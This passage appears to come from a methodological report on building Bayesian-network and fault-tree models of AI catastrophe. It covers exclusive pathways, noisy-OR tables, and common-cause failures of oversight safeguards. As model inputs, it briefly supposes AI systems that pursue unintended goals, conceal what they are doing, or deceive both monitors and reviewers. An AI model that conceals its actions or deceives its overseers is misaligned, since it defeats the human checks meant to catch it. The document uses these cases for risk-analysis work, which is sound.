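Suppose rapid capability gain has probability 0.5. Misuse and loss of control each have probability 0.4 if it happens and 0.1 if it does not, which gives each pathway 0.25 overall. Given rapid gain, both pathways occur with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Without it, the figure is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A constraint that rules out "both" therefore holds with probability 0.84 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, and

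P(rapid gain | not both) = (0.5 × 0.84) / (0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.459.

The constraint lowers the probability of rapid AI progress, even though it is a rule about how to count catastrophes and adds no evidence about AI progress. It also lowers each pathway's probability from 0.25 to 0.180.

The corrected constraint, with its "none of these" state, does better but still fails because it lowers the probability of each pathway to 0.229. It leaves rapid gain at 0.5, but only because of the numbers in this example. If rapid gain started at 0.2, the same method would lower it to about 0.19.

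Crowley, Boerlage and Poole, in *Adding Local Constraints to Bayesian Networks*, call such changes "side effects". In their example, at least one of three professors must teach a course on AI. This requirement affects who will teach it, but should not change the probability that one of them, Alice, is interested in AI. Their remedy, shielding, adds a second node that the modeller also sets to true. Its table gives more weight to the causes that make the constraint harder to satisfy, which cancels the constraint's effect on the causes. Here the weights are proportional to 1/0.84 for rapid gain and 1/0.99 for no rapid gain. The probability of rapid gain returns to 0.5, but the probability of each pathway is still too low, at 0.188.

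Shielding can require a large probability table, because the added node needs all the parents of the constrained nodes as its own parents. In the running example, its parents are all six causes, so the table covers 64 combinations, although a computer can work out the entries. Shielding also fails if some combination of causes makes the constraint impossible to satisfy. The original AND gates have this problem, because both pathways are certain to occur if all four causes of misuse and loss of control are present. No correction can then keep the pathways exclusive without making that combination of causes impossible.

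When the pathways are not certain, the modeller can combine the two ideas by making "rapid gain" a parent of the constraint node. The constraint then gets separate entries for the two cases:

| Auxiliary node | Constraint true, rapid gain | Constraint true, no rapid gain |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Loss of control | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| None of these | 0.20 | 0.356 |
| Not applicable | 0 | 0 |

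The left column uses the formulas for a non-exhaustive list, with 0.4 as each pathway's probability. The right column uses the same formulas with 0.1, then multiplies the results by 4/9 so that the constraint is equally likely to be true in both cases. Rapid gain stays at 0.5 and each pathway at 0.25. But every additional yes-or-no common cause doubles the size of the constraint table, and the pathways' probabilities must not sum to more than one in any column.

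### Recording which pathway came first

None of these repairs would be necessary if the modeller didn't set a node to true. The "first pathway" node from the previous section avoids this. It only records the order, and since nobody has observed it, it has no effect on the probabilities above it. If each pathway has an even chance of coming first when both occur, the methods compare like this:

| Method | Rapid gain | Each pathway | Either pathway |
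|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.415 |
| "Not both" constraint | 0.459 | 0.180 | 0.361 |
| "Not both" with shielding | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.377 |
| Corrected constraint, ignoring the common cause | 0.500 | 0.229 | 0.458 |
| Corrected constraint with rapid gain as a parent | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| "First pathway" node | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.415 |

The last two rows both leave rapid gain unchanged but give different probabilities of catastrophe. The right one depends on what the experts meant. If 0.4 was the probability that misuse would be the one pathway to cause the catastrophe, the events were already exclusive and the probability of catastrophe is 0.500. If 0.4 was the probability that misuse would cause a catastrophe unless something else did so first, the probability of catastrophe is 0.415. Fenton and colleagues' second requirement is therefore appropriate only for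 the first meaning. An expert who considers one pathway at a time probably has the second meaning in mind, so the modeller should ask which was intended.

The "first pathway" node needs judgements about order, but the modeller can derive these by treating the pathways as competing hazards. A hazard is the rate at which a pathway causes catastrophes, given that none has happened yet. If pathway i has a constant rate λᵢ and all the rates add up to λ, then

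P(pathway i comes first, by time T) = (λᵢ/λ) × (1 − e^(−λT)).

If pathway i would cause a catastrophe in the period with probability p when it is the only pathway, then λᵢT = −ln(1 − p). For three pathways with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the formula gives each a probability of coming first of 0.259, 0.351 and 0.181, respectively. Assuming instead that the pathways in any overlap are equally likely to come first gives 0.260, 0.345 and 0.185, which are almost the same.

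Constant rates are a strong assumption, however. If the pathways with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 are misuse and loss of control, and there are no others, constant rates imply that misuse comes first with probability 0.30 and loss of control with probability 0.40. If misuse is only a danger in the first half of the period and loss of control only in the second, the probabilities are instead 0.40 for misuse and 0.30 for loss of control. An expert who thinks that misuse is possible now but that loss of control requires much better AI should therefore give separate probabilities for earlier and later years. If the pathways share a cause, the modeller also has to do the calculation separately for each state of that cause.

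Engineers can also write the order of events into a fault tree. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization and Transformation* (2015) uses expressions such as "A, then B, then C", which excludes "B, then A, then C". Not all such expressions are mutually exclusive, though. "A without B" and "C, then A" are both true if C happens, A follows and B never happens.

### Event trees and chain event graphs

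The outcomes of an event tree are already mutually exclusive, and the tree can also leave out sequences of events that cannot happen. *A Separation theorem for Chain Event Graphs* (Thwaites and Smith, 2015) gives an example in which people who never show a certain symptom never develop the related disease, so the tree has no branch for disease without the symptom. For the case above, the tree would first branch on whether rapid gain occurs, and then into "misuse first", "loss of control first" and "neither". Rapid gain keeps its probability of 0.5 because later branches do not change the probability of earlier events.

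The drawback of a tree is its size. A tree for the running example would have 64 routes through the six causes before it reached the pathways. A chain event graph makes the tree smaller by merging points if everything that can follow them has the same probabilities. Such points are in the same "position", and the graph has one vertex for each position. Two points are in the same "stage" if just their next branches have the same probabilities, and the graph marks positions that belong to the same stage.

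In *Refining a Bayesian Network using a Chain Event Graph*, Barclay, Hutton and Smith (2013) studied how social background, economic situation and events such as divorce or moving house related to hospital admissions among 890 children in New Zealand. Their tree had 19 branching points, but one of their models needed only eight sets of branch probabilities because some branching points shared a set.

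In the running example with AND gates, routes through the six causes that complete the same pathways lead to the same position, so the 64 routes lead to only eight positions. In four of these, at most one pathway is complete and the outcome is certain. In the other four, two or more pathways are complete, and an expert has to judge which comes first. These judgments require the same five probabilities as the "first pathway" node.

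A chain event graph is more useful when a cause matters only in some circumstances, which a Bayesian network's arrows cannot show. Thwaites and Smith consider these graphs probably the most natural choice when experts are asked how a situation might unfold. The graphs suit a story in which a developer releases a model, attackers adapt it and defences fail. They suit the running example less well, because the six causes in it have no natural order and the modeller would have to invent one.

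Event trees don't remove the problem of common causes either. *Event-Tree Analysis Using Binary Decision Diagrams* (Andrews and Dunnett, 2000) considers trees in which each branch has its own fault tree. If the same component failure appears in several fault trees, the branches depend on each other. The modeller then has to calculate each branch's probability given the earlier ones instead of multiplying the separate results.

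### Exclusive events in fault trees

Standard fault trees assume that basic events are independent, but a single component can sometimes fail in two incompatible ways. For example, a relay can be stuck open or stuck closed. If an analyst enters these as independent events, the tree may produce a minimal cut set that requires both at once.

Twigg, Ramesh and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling mutually exclusive events in fault trees*, solve this by building the exclusive events out of independent ones with AND and NOT gates. For three events, the construction uses an event A, meaning that one of the three occurs, and two artificial events, S₁ and S₂, that select which:

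- the first event is A AND S₁;
- the second is A AND (NOT S₁) AND S₂;
- the third is A AND (NOT S₁) AND (NOT S₂).

No two of these events can occur together. To give them probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, the analyst sets P(A) = 0.06, P(S₁) = 0.02/0.06 = 1/3 and P(S₂) = 0.03/0.04 = 3/4. The second event (A and S₂ without S₁) then has probability 0.06 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.03.

This construction doesn't require setting a constraint to true, so the rest of the fault tree stays the same. But S₁ and S₂ don't stand for anything in the world, so the analyst has to calculate their probabilities from the experts' answers. The construction also replaces basic events, which have no causes in the tree, so using it for misuse, loss of control and war would mean deleting the six causes underneath them. In a model of AI catastrophe, it is better suited to a single cause with several incompatible forms, such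 as armed forces delegating either all or only some of their launch decisions to AI.

Twigg and colleagues warn that building these gates by hand may not be worth the added complexity, because treating exclusive events as independent may have little effect on the results. The effect is small for events as rare as the pathways in the running example, but for two events with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the probability that at least one occurs is 0.70 if they are independent and 0.90 if they are exclusive. Twigg and colleagues also suggested that software could build the gates automatically, and analysts no longer have to do it by hand. PTC's *Inserting and Managing Disjoint Event Groups*, a guide to one commercial program, explains how to declare a group of events exclusive. The program then assigns a probability of zero to any cut set containing two of them.

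## How large do the probability tables grow, and how can they be cut?

Ruling out overlaps changes how the pathway nodes combine, but experts still have to fill in a table for every node that has causes. The tables in the running example are small because each pathway has only two causes, but a more realistic model would have more. "Oversight fails" could depend on how many reviewers a developer employs, how skilled they are, how much time they get, what tools they have and how well AI systems can hide what they are doing.

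The number of free entries in a node's table is

(s − 1) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

where s is the number of states of the node and r₁ to rₙ are the numbers of states of its n parents. The product of the parents' states is the number of rows in the table, and each row needs s − 1 judgements.

| Number of parents | Yes-or-no parents, yes-or-no node | Three-state parents, yes-or-no node | Three-state parents, three-state node |
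|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 486 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 118,098 |

An extra yes-or-no parent doubles the table, while an extra state for the node itself adds only one entry per row. Giving ten parents three states each instead of two makes the table 58 times as large, so scales such as "low, medium, high" add many entries when a node has many parents.

*Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) reviews ways of shrinking such tables. The simplest is pruning, in which the modeller asks experts to rank a node's parents by influence and deletes the arrow from the least influential one. Each yes-or-no parent removed halves the table. Pruning assumes that the deleted parent makes no difference once you know the others, so experts should rank parents by how much they would matter if they occurred.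 The crisis node already accounts for the fact that an interstate crisis may be unlikely, so a low probability is no reason to delete its arrow.

### Intermediate nodes

If "catastrophe" had all six causes of the running example as direct parents, its table would have 64 rows. Parent divorcing reduces this number by grouping the causes and adding an intermediate node for each group. With two groups of three, each intermediate node has 2³ = 8 rows and "catastrophe" has 4, for a total of 20. The running example uses three groups of two, which also gives 4 + 4 + 4 + 8 = 20 rows. If an OR gate fills the "catastrophe" table, experts only need to judge 12 of them.

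The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask experts which causes strengthen or weaken each other's effects, and put those causes in the same group.
2. Define an intermediate node for each group.
3. Ask for the intermediate node's table, or agree on a logic gate that fills it.
4. Ask for the table of the outcome given the intermediate nodes.

The causes in a group can now affect the outcome only through their intermediate node, so the model loses any interaction between individual causes in different groups. Suppose the modeller had grouped the six causes by type, under intermediate nodes called "Danger" and "Trigger". "Danger" is true if a dangerous model is widely available, AI systems pursue unintended goals or armed forces delegate decisions to AI. "Trigger" is true if attackers defeat the safeguards, oversight fails or an interstate crisis occurs.

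With the original AND gates, a catastrophe requires a particular danger to occur together with its own trigger. But the new table has a single entry for "danger and trigger", which has to cover both a widely available AI model with defeated safeguards (certain catastrophe) and a widely available AI model with an interstate crisis (no catastrophe). Setting this entry to 0.39 gives the correct overall probability of 0.059, but the grouped model then gives wrong results for countermeasures. If attackers could never defeat the safeguards, the probability of catastrophe should fall by a third, to 0.040. In the grouped model it falls only to 0.050.

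The grouped model also leads to questions that an expert can't sensibly answer. She can think about how likely loss of control is because it is a recognisable event, but the likelihood of a catastrophe given a danger and a trigger depends entirely on which danger and which trigger. The same problem arises when a modeller invents a node only to keep the tables small. *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Caballero) describes a model of software defects with five "dummy" nodes, added only to limit each node to two parents.

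At the extreme, the modeller can send all the parents through one intermediate node and fill its table with a logic gate. A yes-or-no outcome then needs only two numbers, however many parents feed the gate. Drury and colleagues call this a simple canonical model. For loss of control with an AND gate, the expert would give one probability for when both causes are present and another for every other case. The expert would therefore have to give loss of control the same probability when goals are unintended but oversight works (0.02 in the relaxed table) as when neither cause is present.

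### Noisy-OR

Noisy-OR shrinks the probability table without adding anything for the expert to interpret. It applies to yes-or-no nodes and treats each cause as having its own chance of producing the effect. *A Score-and-Search Approach to Learning Bayesian Networks with Noisy-OR Relations* (2020) traces the method to Good in 1961 and Pearl in 1988.

Suppose "oversight fails" has three possible causes. Each has a strength, which is the probability that the cause, if present, makes oversight fail. The strength is 0.3 for reviewers being unable to keep up with the volume of AI output, 0.2 for the developer cutting testing short, and 0.1 for AI systems concealing what they are doing. There is also a leak of 0.02, the probability that oversight fails for a reason the model doesn't list.

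If all three causes are present, oversight works only if every one of them, and the leak, fails to break it. The probabilities of that are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.98. Noisy-OR assumes that these are independent, so they multiply:

P(oversight fails) = 1 − (0.98 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.506.

In general, with leak L and strengths z₁, z₂ and so on,

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − L) × (1 − z₁) × (1 − z₂) × …,

where the product includes only the causes that are present. This fills in all eight rows:

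| Causes present | Probability that oversight fails |
|---|---|
| None | 0.020 |
| Concealment | 0.118 |
| Short testing | 0.216 |
| Overloaded reviewers | 0.314 |
| Short testing and concealment | 0.294 |
| Overloaded reviewers and concealment | 0.383 |
| Overloaded reviewers and short testing | 0.451 |
| All three | 0.506 |

If the causes are independent and each has an even chance of being present, oversight fails with probability 0.29 overall, close to the 0.30 in the running example.

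The expert answers four questions here instead of eight, and with ten causes she would answer 11 instead of 1,024. The questions are also simpler. She might be asked, "If reviewers cannot keep up and no other cause of failure is present, how likely is oversight to fail?" Maaskant and Druzdzel, in *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences*, attribute much of noisy-OR's popularity to questions like this, which involve only one cause.

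The leak makes the wording delicate. "Nothing else" can mean no other listed cause, or no other cause at all. Henrion's version of noisy-OR uses the first reading and Díez's uses the second. Druzdzel's lecture slides *Canonical Models* present the two versions as mathematically equivalent, but the modeller has to know which question the expert answered. If she was thinking only of the listed causes, her answer p already includes the leak, and the strength is

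z = 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − L).

A modeller who skips this conversion counts the leak again for every cause. When all three causes are present, this raises the probability of the effect from 0.51 to 0.54 with a leak of 0.02, and from 0.60 to 0.79 with a leak of 0.2. The error matters for AI risk because nobody can be confident that the unlisted causes are negligible.

### Where noisy-OR fails for AI risk

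Noisy-OR can be badly wrong when causes act mainly in combination. In the relaxed table, loss of control had a probability of 0.50 with both causes, 0.02 with unintended goals alone and 0 with failed oversight alone. An expert who considers one cause at a time would give those last two values as the strengths. Noisy-OR then assigns 0.02 to both causes together, although she believes 0.50 and answered every question correctly. This reduces the probability of the whole pathway from 0.0164 to 0.002, about an eighth of the correct value.

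Maaskant and Druzdzel's remedy is what they call a DeMorgan gate. It combines causes that promote an effect with conditions that block it:

P(effect) = [1 − (1 − L)(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…] × (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

The first bracket is noisy-OR. Each d is the probability that a blocking condition prevents an effect that would otherwise have occurred, so an expert can judge it only for a case in which a cause is present. The modeller therefore asks for the probability of the effect with one cause present and no block (p), asks again with the block in place (q), and calculates d = 1 − q/p.

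For loss of control, unintended goals are the cause and working oversight is the block. The expert gives p = 0.50 and q = 0.02, so d = 0.96. With no leak, the formula reproduces the relaxed table exactly from only these two answers.

Another remedy is to treat a combination of causes as a cause in its own right. *The Noisy-Logical Distribution and its Application to Causal Inference* (Yuille and Lu, 2007) extends noisy-OR in this way. *Recursive noisy OR* (Lemmer and Gossink, 2004) gives a rule for estimating the effect from probabilities that experts enter for combinations of dependent causes. The modeller has to choose only a few combinations, because six causes form 15 pairs and 63 combinations in all (counting single causes), nearly as many as the full table has rows. In the running example, each pathway is already a pair of causes, so "catastrophe" could be a noisy-OR of three pairs,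 with three strengths and a leak.

Noisy-OR also fails when one safeguard blocks several causes. Suppose a hacker and a disloyal employee each try to steal a dangerous model. Without monitoring, each attempt would succeed with probability 0.9. The developer's monitoring system has a 0.7 probability of stopping an attempt, so each attempt alone succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If both people try, noisy-OR gives

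1 − (0.73 × 0.73) = 0.47.

This is correct if the system catches or misses each of them independently. But if the system either works and stops everyone, or has a flaw that lets everyone through, the theft succeeds with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.30. With ten such attempts, noisy-OR gives 0.96, while the correct answer is still 0.30.

The DeMorgan gate gives 0.30 because it applies the safeguard once to the combined effect of the causes. The modeller therefore has to ask the expert whether monitoring that missed the hacker would probably miss the employee too, which noisy-OR would not have required. A blocking condition in the gate also acts on every cause, including the leak. If a safeguard stops hackers but not employees, the modeller should first combine it with the hacker in an intermediate node, then add the employee.

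### Noisy-MAX for graded harm

Noisy-MAX extends noisy-OR to outcomes with more than two ordered levels, such as no harm, serious harm and catastrophic harm. Each cause independently produces some level of harm, and the outcome is the highest of these levels. For each cause, the expert gives the probability of each level, assuming that the other causes are absent.

To combine the answers, the modeller multiplies the probabilities that each cause stays at or below a given level. Suppose misuse and loss of control have the following effects when they occur:

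| Harm | Misuse alone | Loss of control alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Serious | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Catastrophic | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.44 |

The probability that neither causes harm is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The probability that harm is at most serious is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The probability of "serious" harm is therefore 0.56 − 0.20 = 0.36, and that of "catastrophic" harm is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.

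Li, Poupart and van Beek (2011) give the number of entries as (d − 1)² × n when the node and its n parents all have d states. A three-state node with ten three-state parents needs 40 entries, plus two for a leak, instead of the 118,098 in the full table.

Noisy-MAX needs fewer probabilities because it assumes that harms do not add up. If misuse and loss of control were each certain to cause serious harm and nothing worse, noisy-MAX would give serious harm for the two together, with no chance of a catastrophe. This rules out the accumulative catastrophes that Kasirzadeh describes. A modeller who takes those seriously needs to ask experts directly about the combination.

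### Ranked nodes

The ranked nodes method of Fenton and colleagues is for qualities that people describe on a scale from "very low" to "very high", such as the quality of a testing team. It turns the scale into numbers between 0 and 1. With five states, "very low" covers 0 to 0.2, "low" covers 0.2 to 0.4, and so on. The modeller then fills the table in four steps:

1. Ask experts what they expect when the parents take extreme values, for example when one is very high and the other very low.
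2. Choose a formula that fits the answers: a weighted average, a weighted minimum, a weighted maximum or a mixture of minimum and maximum.
3. Agree on a weight for each parent and a variance for the remaining uncertainty.
4. Use a Normal distribution, cut off at 0 and 1, to spread probability around the value that the formula gives.

In a model for a telecoms company, the effectiveness of testing depended on staff quality (weight 3) and process quality (weight 1), with a variance of 0.01. Suppose staff quality is low and process quality is very high. The midpoints of those states are 0.3 and 0.9, so the weighted average is (3 × 0.3 + 0.9)/4 = 0.45. Effectiveness is then medium with probability 0.62, low with probability 0.30 and high with probability 0.07.

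A weighted average allows a good process to make up for poor staff. If good staff and a good process are both necessary, the weighted minimum is better. It calculates one average per parent, giving that parent extra weight, and uses the lowest. For example, if the parents have values of 0.9 and 0.1, and each average gives one parent a weight of 3 and the other a weight of 1, the averages are 0.7 and 0.3. The result is therefore 0.3, whereas a plain average would give 0.5.

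Fenton and colleagues had first tried to fill in this table by hand. With five states for the node and each of its two parents, it had 125 entries. The engineers kept going back to change earlier answers, which often made the table worse. In the finished version, with staff of medium quality, improving the process from very low to low raised the most likely effectiveness from medium to high, but improving it further brought effectiveness back to medium. A weighted average with positive weights can't produce such a reversal.

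The method suits a node like "quality of oversight" better than "catastrophe", which either happens or doesn't. Relying on the probabilities it gives for extreme states is also risky. In the example above, the probability of very high effectiveness is about 0.0002, a figure no expert judged. Doubling the variance raises it almost thirtyfold, to about 0.007, but leaves the most likely state unchanged. If a model of AI catastrophe depends on the chance that oversight turns out extremely weak, an expert should judge that chance directly.

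### Interpolation

Experts can also judge a few rows of the table, called anchors, and let the modeller calculate the rows between them. Drury and colleagues list several such methods. Some interpolate the probabilities themselves, and others first fit a distribution to each anchor row. A simple version needs the probability when no cause is present, the probability when all are present, and a weight for each cause. For each row in between, the modeller moves from the lower anchor towards the upper one in proportion to the weights of the causes present.

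With anchors of 0.02 and 0.506 for "oversight fails" and weights of 3, 2 and 1, interpolation gives 0.02 + (3/6 × 0.486) = 0.263 for overloaded reviewers alone and 0.425 for overloaded reviewers and short testing. Noisy-OR gave 0.314 and 0.451. The results differ because interpolation always adds the same amount for each cause, whereas in noisy-OR a cause adds less when others are present.

When causes matter only jointly, interpolation overestimates the risk, whereas noisy-OR underestimates it. For loss of control, the anchors are 0 and 0.50. If the expert gives both causes equal weight, the probability of loss of control given either cause alone is 0.25. The pathway's probability becomes 0.10, six times the value from the relaxed table. A third anchor, at "unintended goals, oversight works", would reveal the mistake.

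### How accurate are the shortcuts?

Maaskant and Druzdzel tested whether people give better probabilities through these rules than by filling in the table. They had 24 students play a computer game with four yes-or-no inputs and an output of success or failure. Two inputs promoted success and two worked against it. Each student made 160 attempts, so the researchers knew what frequencies the student had seen. The students then gave all 16 probabilities of the full table and, separately, the strengths for a DeMorgan gate. The order of these two tasks was random.

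The researchers excluded one student who seemed to have confused the two kinds of input. The average error, measured as the distance between the answers and the observed frequencies, was 0.238 with the gate and 0.257 with the full table, which was not a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.14). The test also favoured the gate, because a DeMorgan gate had generated the game's outcomes. Even so, the students did about as well with far fewer numbers, and the reduction grows with the number of parents. For ten parents, Maaskant and Druzdzel count 21 questions instead of 1,024.

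Fenton and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that did find better results with noisy-OR than with complete tables, but it too assumed that the true relationship followed noisy-OR. Participants seemed to answer more accurately when asked about a cause with all others absent, including the unlisted ones, than when asked with Henrion's wording.

To test how often real relationships follow the rule, Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2013), in *Knowledge Engineering for Bayesian Networks*, used an algorithm to find the noisy-MAX table closest to each table in three existing networks, Alarm, Hailfinder and Hepar II. In an earlier version of the study, they report a surprisingly good fit for as many as half of the tables. That is encouraging for such a simple rule, but many tables don't fit it well, and none of the networks was about AI.

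A poor fit in one table may not change the final answer much. *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* compares a real, hand-built network with a version that uses noisy-OR. Such studies have generally found that noisy-OR has only a minor effect on a network's performance, although careless use can reduce performance substantially.

Drury and colleagues compared several structural methods on a network of cardiovascular risk, whose tables came from about 205,000 health records. They used the anxiety node, which has four parents: hypertension, sex, depression and sleep duration. Sleep duration has three states and the others have two, so the table has 24 free entries. For each method, they searched for the parameter values that brought the simplified table as close as possible to the original, then added up the absolute errors over the 24 rows.

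| Method | Free entries | Total error | Average error per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple canonical model | 2 | 1.269 | 0.053 |
| Intermediate node for two parents | 8 | 0.507 | 0.021 |
| Independent causes | 9 | 0.552 | 0.023 |
| Pruning one parent | 12 | 0.649 | 0.027 |
| Independent groups of causes | 14 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

The "independent causes" family, which includes noisy-OR, gives each parent its own uncertain mechanism and can combine the mechanisms by any logical rule. "Independent groups of causes" also allows parents to share a mechanism, much as the two causes of a pathway do in the running example. Drury and colleagues write that both methods have lower error than the intermediate node. Their own scores support this for independent groups of causes, but independent causes had higher error than the intermediate node and needed one more entry.

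These errors are the smallest the search could find. No expert supplied any of the numbers, and an expert might not have found the structures. The best intermediate node, for example, was true for people who have hypertension and sleep more than nine hours. The probabilities of anxiety were also often low, so an average error of 0.02 could be large relative to the probability. An error of that size would be a serious problem in the running example, where whole pathways have probabilities of 0.01 to 0.03.

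Drury and colleagues recommend pruning weak parents first, then treating the remaining parents as independent causes, and grouping them if the independence assumption suppresses important interactions. There are no records of AI catastrophe to calculate the error from, but the modeller can look for those interactions by asking the expert to judge a few rows that noisy-OR has already filled in, starting with the row where all the causes are present. In the loss-of-control example, she would say 0.50 where noisy-OR had produced 0.02.

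## What happens to the estimate when pathways share causes?

A model can give the wrong total even when every row of a probability table is right, if it ignores that the causes feeding the table tend to occur together. The running example treats its six causes as independent, but a race to release the next AI model could weaken both safeguards and oversight. Unlike the artificial dependence that a constraint node creates, this kind reflects something in the world, and leaving it out causes much larger errors at some gates than at others.

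### Limits at OR gates and AND gates

Suppose a modeller knows how likely each of n events is, but not how they go together. The combined probability still has to lie within certain limits:

- At an OR gate, it is at least the largest of the individual probabilities and at most their sum (or 1, if the sum is greater than 1).
- At an AND gate, it is at most the smallest of the individual probabilities and at least their sum minus (n − 1) (or 0, if that is negative).

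The three pathways in the running example have probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, so assuming independence gives a 0.059 probability of catastrophe. The true value could be as low as 0.03, if misuse and war happen only when loss of control also happens, or as high as 0.06, if no two pathways happen together. Raising the probability of loss of control from 0.03 to 0.05 gives an estimate of 0.078 under independence and a range of 0.05 to 0.08. Both estimates are close to their upper limits, so they can't be much too low, but they could be too high by at most a factor of three, the number of pathways.

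Wrongly assuming independence can cause a proportionally larger error at an AND gate than at an OR gate. Suppose a developer has two safeguards against an AI system with unintended goals: a program that monitors its actions and staff who review its work. Each fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01, but if they always fail together, the probability is 0.1, ten times as high. With a third safeguard of the same quality, independence gives 0.001 and the maximum is still 0.1, so an estimate that assumes independence could be too low by a factor of 100.

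### A common cause, worked through

Suppose the developer rushes its release with probability 0.2. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.4 if it does and 0.025 if it doesn't. Taken alone, each safeguard is as reliable as before:

(0.2 × 0.4) + (0.8 × 0.025) = 0.1.

But the probability that both fail is

(0.2 × 0.4²) + (0.8 × 0.025²) = 0.0325,

more than three times the 0.01 that independence gives. The reason is that one failure is evidence of a rush. Once you know the monitor has failed, the probability that the developer is rushing rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the probability that the reviewers fail rises from 0.1 to 0.325.

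The same common cause lowers the probability of failure at an OR gate, though the effect is proportionally smaller than at an AND gate. At least one safeguard fails with probability 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.0325 = 0.1675, compared with 0.19 under independence.

If the common cause has probability c, and each safeguard fails with probability h when it is present and l when it is absent, the joint probability exceeds the independent one by

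c(1 − c)(h − l)².

Here that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.375² = 0.0225. A cause adds nothing if it is certain to be present, because c(1 − c) is then zero, and almost nothing if it barely changes the failure probabilities, because the difference is squared. The modeller can use this to check quickly whether a suspected common cause is worth including.

Dependence can also change which countermeasure looks best. Under independence, a third safeguard cuts the probability of total failure by a factor of ten. With the common cause, the probability falls only from 0.0325 to 0.0128, because rushing would probably weaken the new safeguard too. If the developer never rushed, the probability that the original two safeguards both fail would be only 0.0006.

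### Adding the cause as a node

The most direct remedy is to draw "developer rushes" as a parent of both safeguards. An expert then gives five probabilities instead of two: one for the cause and two for each safeguard. Ten safeguards would need 21. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of ways to elicit dependence, describes this as adding auxiliary variables, which the modeller chooses because their uncertainty is easier to judge. For a project whose activities have related costs, the modeller can add an outside factor that affects several of them instead of asking how each cost varies with the others.

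A single node for whether the developer is rushing is enough only if the safeguards fail independently once its state is known. If the safeguards are also all vulnerable to deception by the AI system, the model needs another node for whether the system is deceptive, and the expert then has to estimate four probabilities for each safeguard instead of two.

Experts may also answer these questions with "confusion of the inverse", which Werner and colleagues list among the known biases. Asked how likely the monitor is to fail if the developer rushes (0.4), an expert might instead give the probability that the developer was rushing if the monitor failed (0.8). The modeller can catch this by asking separately for each safeguard's overall probability of failure. With 0.8 in place of 0.4, the table gives the monitor an overall failure probability of 0.18, and an expert who believes it is 0.1 will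 see that something is wrong.

### The beta factor and its relatives

Nuclear engineers often face too many shared causes to draw in a fault tree, such as a bad batch of parts, a mistaken maintenance procedure, or a flooded room. They call the result a common-cause failure and estimate its total effect without listing the causes.

The simplest method is the beta factor. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, defines it by splitting a component's failure probability Q into two parts:

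Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

The first part covers failures of that component alone, and the second covers failures that take out the whole group. For two safeguards, the probability that both fail is approximately

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

With Q = 0.1, the probability that both safeguards fail is 0.018 if β is 0.1, and about 0.0325 if β is 0.27, the same as in the rushed release example. Besides the safeguard's own failure probability, the expert only has to estimate β. A suitable question would be "If the monitor fails, how likely is it that the same cause also makes the reviewers fail?" Asking how likely the reviewers are to fail if the monitor does is slightly different, because the answer would include coincidental failures.

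The β formula assumes that every shared cause disables all the safeguards, so it can overstate the probability of total failure. With three safeguards and a β of 0.27, it gives 0.027, about twice the 0.0128 from the explicit node. A modeller who relied on it would conclude that the third safeguard was almost worthless. The Multiple Greek Letter method adds γ, the probability that a cause shared by two safeguards also disables the third. With β at 0.3, the probability of total failure is 0.014 if γ is 0.4 and 0.030 if every shared cause disables all three.

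The alpha-factor method, which the NRC uses in its plant models, starts from counts of past failures. If 100 failure events in a group of three components involved one component 90 times, two components 7 times and all three 3 times, the alpha factors are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The NRC had records of 341 common-cause events from between 1989 and 2021. Nobody has such records for safeguards against an AI catastrophe, so the beta factor is the more realistic choice. The NRC considers the beta factor useful when information on common-cause failures is limited.

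The modeller still has to decide which safeguards belong in a group. Under US standards for nuclear risk analysis, modellers consider service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. In AI, for example, two monitoring programs built on the same language model share a design and may miss the same things.

### Correlations and copulas

Experts can also estimate the dependence directly. For two yes-or-no events, they need to give only one conditional probability, such as the chance that the reviewers fail if the monitor fails. Multiplying this probability, 0.325, by the monitor's 0.1 chance of failure gives a 0.0325 probability that both fail. One conditional probability is not enough for quantities on a scale, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack.

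A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. It works with percentiles, so the modeller can choose the dependence without changing the individual distributions. Suppose each safeguard faces an uncertain level of difficulty and fails if that level is in the top 10% of its range. The modeller asks, "If the monitor's task is harder than its median, how likely is the reviewers' task to be harder than its median too?" An answer of 1/2 means no relationship. If the expert says 2/3 and the modeller uses a normal copula, the correlation ρ follows from

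1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π = 2/3,

which gives ρ = 0.5. The probability that both safeguards fail is then 0.032, almost the same as in the common-cause example.

However, the expert only answered a question about medians, and the failures happen in the tails. A Gumbel copula, which ties extreme high values together more strongly, can fit the same answer and give different results:

| Assumption | Both fail, if each fails with probability 0.1 | Both fail, if each fails with probability 0.01 |
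|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Normal copula | 0.032 | 0.0013 |
| Gumbel copula | 0.046 | 0.0042 |
| Always fail together | 0.100 | 0.0100 |

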